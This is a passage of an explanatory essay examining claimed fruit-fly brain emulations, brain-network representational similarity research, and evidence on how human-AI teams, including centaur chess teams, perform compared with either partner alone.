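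Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) ("Has a fly's brain really been transferred to a computer?") reports Andregg's claim of 91 percent behavioral accuracy. The same percentage of predictions were correct in the 2024 study, which had no simulated body and tested mainly feeding and grooming circuits. If Andregg's figure comes from that study, it does not measure how closely the fly in the video behaved like a real one.

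Independent specialists rejected the word "uploaded". The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation research, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) that routines in the body model produced the walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on and off. The glowing neural activity in the video came from a separate model of the fly's visual system. Kenneth Hayworth, who advised Eon, wrote in a post quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had told the company not to make the claim without very good evidence.

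In the most telling reply, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm's nervous system, with 302 neurons, to a virtual fly's body, and used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the fly walked, although worms have no legs. The trained network had produced the walking, and neuroscientists interviewed for the article thought that a randomly connected brain might have worked just as well as the worm's. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy", and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

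A simulated animal that behaves realistically is weak evidence that the simulated brain is accurate. Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to compare activity in the simulation with activity in living flies, both during tasks and at rest. Researchers could also replace the connectome with a random one and leave the rest unchanged, as Shiu and colleagues did with their shuffled connections. The stronger form of the difference-in-kind view predicts that even an accurate copy will lack some ability, but nobody can test that until they have a copy known to be accurate.

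#### Newer maps and larger brains

The maps are improving quickly. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that includes connections between a fly's nervous system and its body. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, compares earlier maps to "a brain in a vat". Another recent map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, and programmers have used it to make virtual flies play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

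The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and found that most of those whose code he could locate didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, made little use of what it saw and couldn't play other songs. He also lists what a connectome leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. He thinks a working loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

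Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. In late 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They estimated the connections from data on many animals and didn't have the simulation perform a task. The result is therefore more evidence of what computers can handle than of what a copied mouse brain could do.

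Andregg believes that Eon's fly is conscious in a limited way, while Mineault flatly denies that virtual fly brains are. The fly's walking can't settle this, because matching behavior provides no direct evidence about experience. Even a simulation that matched every spike in a living fly would not resolve the argument between Chalmers and Pearce over replacing neurons one by one.

### Whether networks and brains represent things alike

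Researchers can also compare brains and digital networks without copying either, by testing whether training leads networks to organize information as brains do. A picture of a cat activates many neurons in a brain, or many units in a network, each by a different amount. This pattern of activity is a representation of the cat. A brain's neurons don't correspond one to one with a network's units, so researchers can't compare the patterns directly.

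Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem by measuring the differences between patterns within each system and then comparing those differences across systems. Suppose the patterns in a brain differ by 0.2 for a cat and a dog, 0.9 for a cat and a truck, and 0.8 for a dog and a truck. In a network, the three differences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6. In both systems, the cat and dog patterns are closer to each other than to the truck pattern, and the two lists of differences correlate almost perfectly. Another method fits an equation that predicts each neuron's activity from the activity of the network's units, then tests the equation on new pictures.

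Daniel Yamins and colleagues used the second method in 2014. They trained networks only to name objects in pictures and found that networks that did this better also better predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognizing objects. Their best network predicted about half of the variation that any model could have explained. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that language models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to better predict brain activity in people who were reading or listening. For some recordings, the best model explained nearly all the variation that wasn't noise.

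In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that capable networks converge on similar representations because they all model the same world. They found that stronger language models match image models more closely in which things they represent as alike, even though one kind learns from words and the other from pictures. But the match reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. Photographs and captions also both come from people, who choose what to photograph and what to write about.

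These findings count against a strong version of the difference-in-kind view, which holds that silicon and neurons organize the same information in unrelated ways. But the measures can overstate how much a network resembles a brain.

One problem is that the two systems may respond to different features that happen to occur together. If every animal in a set of pictures stands on grass and every vehicle on a road, a network that detects only backgrounds will group the pictures just as a brain that recognizes objects does. In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this criticism of vision research and called for experiments that vary one feature at a time.

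Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. Brain activity changes slowly, so two moments close together look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign moments at random to fitting and testing, a model can score well from this similarity alone. A trivial measure of how close together two moments were beat the language models. Untrained language models had also scored well, but on one set of recordings the length of a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for all of their success.

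The percentages also need careful reading, because researchers usually divide a model's result by the best result that the noise allows. If only 20 percent of the variation in a recording is repeatable and a model explains 18 percent, the reported score is 90 percent. This is a fair way to judge the model, but 82 percent of the recorded variation remains unexplained, and better instruments might reveal differences within it.

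The most promising result for the difference-in-kind view would be that digital networks become less like brains as they become more capable, however they are trained. Drew Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that as image networks became more accurate at naming objects, they became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex and relied on different parts of the picture. But when the researchers trained networks to pay attention to the parts that people find important, the networks were accurate and also predicted the neurons' activity better, while still running on ordinary digital chips.

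## People and AI working together

If people and AI systems have different strengths, a team that gives each job to whichever does it better should beat either alone. If AI is just further along one scale, people should add less as it improves, and eventually nothing. To tell which is happening, researchers have to measure how well people alone, AI alone and the two together do on the same task.

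### When a team gains and when it loses

Suppose an insurance office handles 100 claims, half routine and half unusual. An AI system decides 90 percent of the routine claims correctly and 70 percent of the unusual ones. A clerk decides 60 percent of the routine claims correctly and 80 percent of the unusual ones.

| Who decides | Routine claims right (of 50) | Unusual claims right (of 50) | Total |
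|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Clerk alone | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| AI takes routine claims, clerk takes unusual ones | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| A coin toss for each claim | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Clerk takes routine claims, AI takes unusual ones | 30 | 35 | 65 |

The well-organized team beats the AI by five claims. If nobody knows who is better at what and the office tosses a coin, the team does worse than the AI alone, although the clerk is as good at unusual claims as before. If the office sends a share p of each kind of claim to the better partner, the expected total is

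85p + 65(1 − p) = 65 + 20p,

which exceeds 80 only if p is above 0.75. The office has to sort more than three claims in four correctly before the clerk is worth including.

Suppose a new model gets 95 percent of routine claims and 85 percent of unusual ones right. It beats the clerk at both, so the best arrangement is to give it every claim, and the clerk adds nothing to its overall score of 90 percent. People who hold the single-scale view expect this to happen sooner or later. If the new model instead improves to 98 percent on routine claims but stays at 70 percent on unusual ones, it scores 84 percent alone and 89 percent with the clerk, who is as useful as before. Under the profile view, this can continue for as long as developers don't improve the model on unusual claims.

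A team of people and AI that does worse than AI alone may just be badly organized. If the team does better, that doesn't prove that people and AI have different kinds of mind, since two equally skilled clerks can catch each other's mistakes. People and models often fail on different questions, so even if capability is one scale, working together should help somewhat until AI makes hardly any mistakes.

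### The consultants and the jagged frontier

A 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group popularized the phrase "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary of what AI can do. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

One task, inside the frontier, was to come up with a new product and plan its launch in 18 steps. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, reports in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that consultants with AI finished 12.2 percent more of the work, took 25.1 percent less time and produced work that was 40 percent higher in quality. The other task was a business case that required checking a spreadsheet against interview notes, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would fail. According to Business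 Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 percent in the two groups with AI.

None of the three groups tested GPT-4 alone, so the first task shows that GPT-4 helped the consultants, but not that they improved on what it would have produced by itself. In the second, GPT-4 led people to the wrong answer on a problem they could usually solve, as if the clerk had passed the unusual claims to the machine. Since the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, the result doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary consulting. The findings also concern an old model. GPT-4 had been out for three years when the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026).

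### What the early experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error and quality on a common scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically spread by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

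Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners alone, at −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures used in these experiments, the stronger partner would usually have done better working alone.

The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate this, with the same screen layout and equally accurate AI:

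| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel reviews fit this explanation, because people were right 55 percent of the time, which is little better than guessing between two answers. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one have no good reason to overrule the AI, and are likely to make the result worse by doing so.

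The single-scale view doesn't predict that people will make a team's results worse once AI passes them, because a sensible team would let the AI decide. The losses come from how the teams worked. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between person and AI in advance. Those teams beat the better partner by 0.22 on average, but with only four results the true effect could easily be zero. So the 2024 analysis contains almost no tests of dividing the task in advance, the arrangement that wins in the insurance office.

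About 85 percent of the results also came from decisions among fixed options. When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, they did better than either did alone, by 0.19. With only 34 such results, this gain isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but it does differ significantly from the loss on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues think the combination does better on creative work because the work divides naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail.

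People can trust AI too much or too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI system read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Other researchers have found that people sometimes discount correct AI advice.

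### Newer models

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, a possible sign of improvement. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since analyzed 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all new to the comparison, and found much the same pattern as before. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35.

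The evidence is too weak to conclude from the drop from −0.23 to −0.35 that people are becoming more of a hindrance. The confidence intervals overlap widely, only 54 of the 451 experiments tested AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual experiments brings the figure back to −0.20. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes a long time to publish, so few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of 2026.

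Its most useful finding for the dispute is that teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, compared both with people alone and with the better partner. We would expect this from the insurance example, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a lead to follow up, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction of numbers for the new analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

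People can gain little from working with an AI that outperforms them. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 50 doctors. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A team that used both partners well would have scored at least 92 percent, so we can't tell from the doctors' low score with GPT-4 whether they also knew things that it didn't.

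To find out whether the human contribution is shrinking, researchers would have to repeat the same task with successive models, each time measuring how well the AI does alone and with a human. In most fields nobody has done this. Chess players have come closest, over about twenty years of tournaments.

### Mixed teams in chess

A year after losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which both players could consult a program during the game. From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments admitted people, programs and any combination of the two. Players call a mixed team a centaur. By then programs could beat the best human players, yet two amateurs skilled at running chess software won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters with computers. The tournament director Arno Nickel writes that the eight events favored the centaurs, despite some spectacular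 successes by machines playing alone (Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*).

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, analyzed the moves as well as the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by programs playing alone in the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the stronger program's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the programs playing alone. The human-computer teams' lead therefore depends on the measure, though the programs may have made smaller errors because many of their games allowed more thinking time.

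#### How the lead disappeared

By 2014 centaurs had only a small lead over programs playing alone. In 96 games against them over the first 18 of the 29 rounds of that year's Freestyle Battle, centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13. If the two sides had been equally likely to win a decisive game, centaurs would have done this well by luck about 5 percent of the time. Centaurs also played White, who moves first, more often than Black. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black, so an equal split of colors would have given them about 54 percent.

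The centaurs' results also depended on their opponents. The strongest program, a private one running on very powerful computers, had already matched them, with four wins each and 22 draws in 30 games. The centaurs' whole advantage came from the other 66 games, of which they won 20 and lost 9.

According to Nickel, the people helped by steering the opening towards promising positions, deciding which lines deserved more analysis, choosing among moves that a program rated equally and comparing programs that disagreed. But they also lost time, made slips in operating the software and sometimes interfered when the program was right.

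Erdogan Günes would have won one game if he had known which program's evaluation was right. He had a winning queen move, but his programs rated it as no better than a draw, so he traded pieces and reached an equal endgame. His opponent, running another program, noticed how strong the move was while Günes was still thinking. In later tests on the same computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win, and Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage. But comparing programs doesn't require a human, since a computer can also run several and spend longer on positions where they disagree.

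In 2017 a program called Zor won the $20,000 Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum discussion among people involved in the event, Ozymandias and Steamhammer list Zor with 11.5 points after 20 games and several centaurs with 11. Most games were draws. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Thomas A. Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias discuss the result with other players, one of whom attributes most of the wins to errors in prepared openings and to a few weak entrants. Ozymandias still thought that a centaur plays better than a program, but by so little that choosing between them was "more a question of style than one of strength".

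#### Draws and the limits of the game

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, describes a world championship final that ended with 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins came because one player died during the tournament, and the ten opponents who received them shared the title. In August 2026, a little over half the games in the next final had finished, and all were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

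These draws have two possible explanations. Programs may have caught up with people in the few parts of chess where people were still better. Or chess may be a draw whenever both sides play well enough, in which case even a partner with real insight can't win more games. Either explanation would produce draws, so the results can't show which is right. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* includes arguments that people still find mistakes in opening books and benefit from comparing programs. A direct test would match a strong player working with programs against an unaided program, give both sides the same computers and time, and start them from lopsided positions, in which draws are rarer.

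For about a decade after programs overtook the best players, people could still improve the play of programs stronger than themselves. The simplest version of the single-scale view does not easily explain this. Programs on ordinary digital chips later reduced the human role to almost nothing, which is just as hard to explain for anyone who expected that role to last.

### Abilities that a team fails to use

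A team's results depend on its members' abilities and on how well it chooses between their suggestions. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) separated these two factors by simulating chess teams. Each team paired Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human players, with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When the two suggested different moves, a "manager" chose between them.

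In the first experiment the two were about equally strong. The table gives their share of the points against an opposing program, counting a draw as half a point.

| Who chooses when the two disagree | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Nobody; Maia plays alone | 40% |
| Nobody; Leela plays alone | 35% |
| A strong chess program | 48 to 50% |
| A network trained to pick the better partner | 54% |
| An "oracle" that plays out both moves against the actual opponent | 80% |

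The strong program would have scored 94 percent playing its own moves, but it was a mediocre manager when it had to choose between moves suggested by Maia and Leela. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it judged each move by how well it could have played on from there itself, rather than by what Maia and Leela would do next. The trained network was not given the suggested moves. It learned from the position alone which partner tended to do better there, which was more useful for managing the pair than expert knowledge of chess.

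They then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. Both realistic managers gained a little at the first step and nothing at the next two, which resembles how centaurs lost their lead in real tournaments. But the oracle still gained a lot, so a weaker partner may offer good moves long after the team can no longer recognize them.

The oracle's figure overstates what the human style of play contributes, though. Anyone who could see how a game would turn out would benefit from having two moves to choose from, even if both came from ordinary engines. Replacing Maia with an ordinary engine of the same strength would show how much of the gain came from playing like a person. Maia and Leela are also both programs that run on the same kind of chip. Their different strengths come from their training, so a gain from teamwork is not evidence of a difference in substrate.

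### Contributions that need no special ability

People can also be useful to a team for reasons unrelated to how well they think. A doctor may have to sign a prescription because the law holds a doctor responsible for it. A clerk may be the only one with permission to open a customer's file. A nurse may know that a patient looked worse this morning than the notes suggest. In Goh's experiment, somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant findings, so GPT-4's score of 92 percent doesn't measure that part of a doctor's work.

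Local information can matter a great deal in software. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced developers carry out 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and allowed AI tools for about half of them. The developers took 19 percent longer with the tools, although they had expected to be faster. METR thought one likely reason was that they knew their projects so well, including requirements nobody had written down. Those tools date from early 2025 and are much weaker than today's. More importantly, a new human colleague would also lack the advantage of years of familiarity with a project.

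Existing experiments do a poor job of separating such contributions from ability. The 2024 meta-analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI system can do only with the other's help, because it required a score for each working alone. Researchers could instead give an AI system the same records, instruments and permissions as its human partner, then measure whether adding the person still improves the result. In the insurance office, the clerk's ten-point lead on unusual claims might disappear if the AI could read old letters and telephone the customer. If the lead remained, the next step would be to retrain the AI on thousands of unusual claims before attributing the lead to its hardware.
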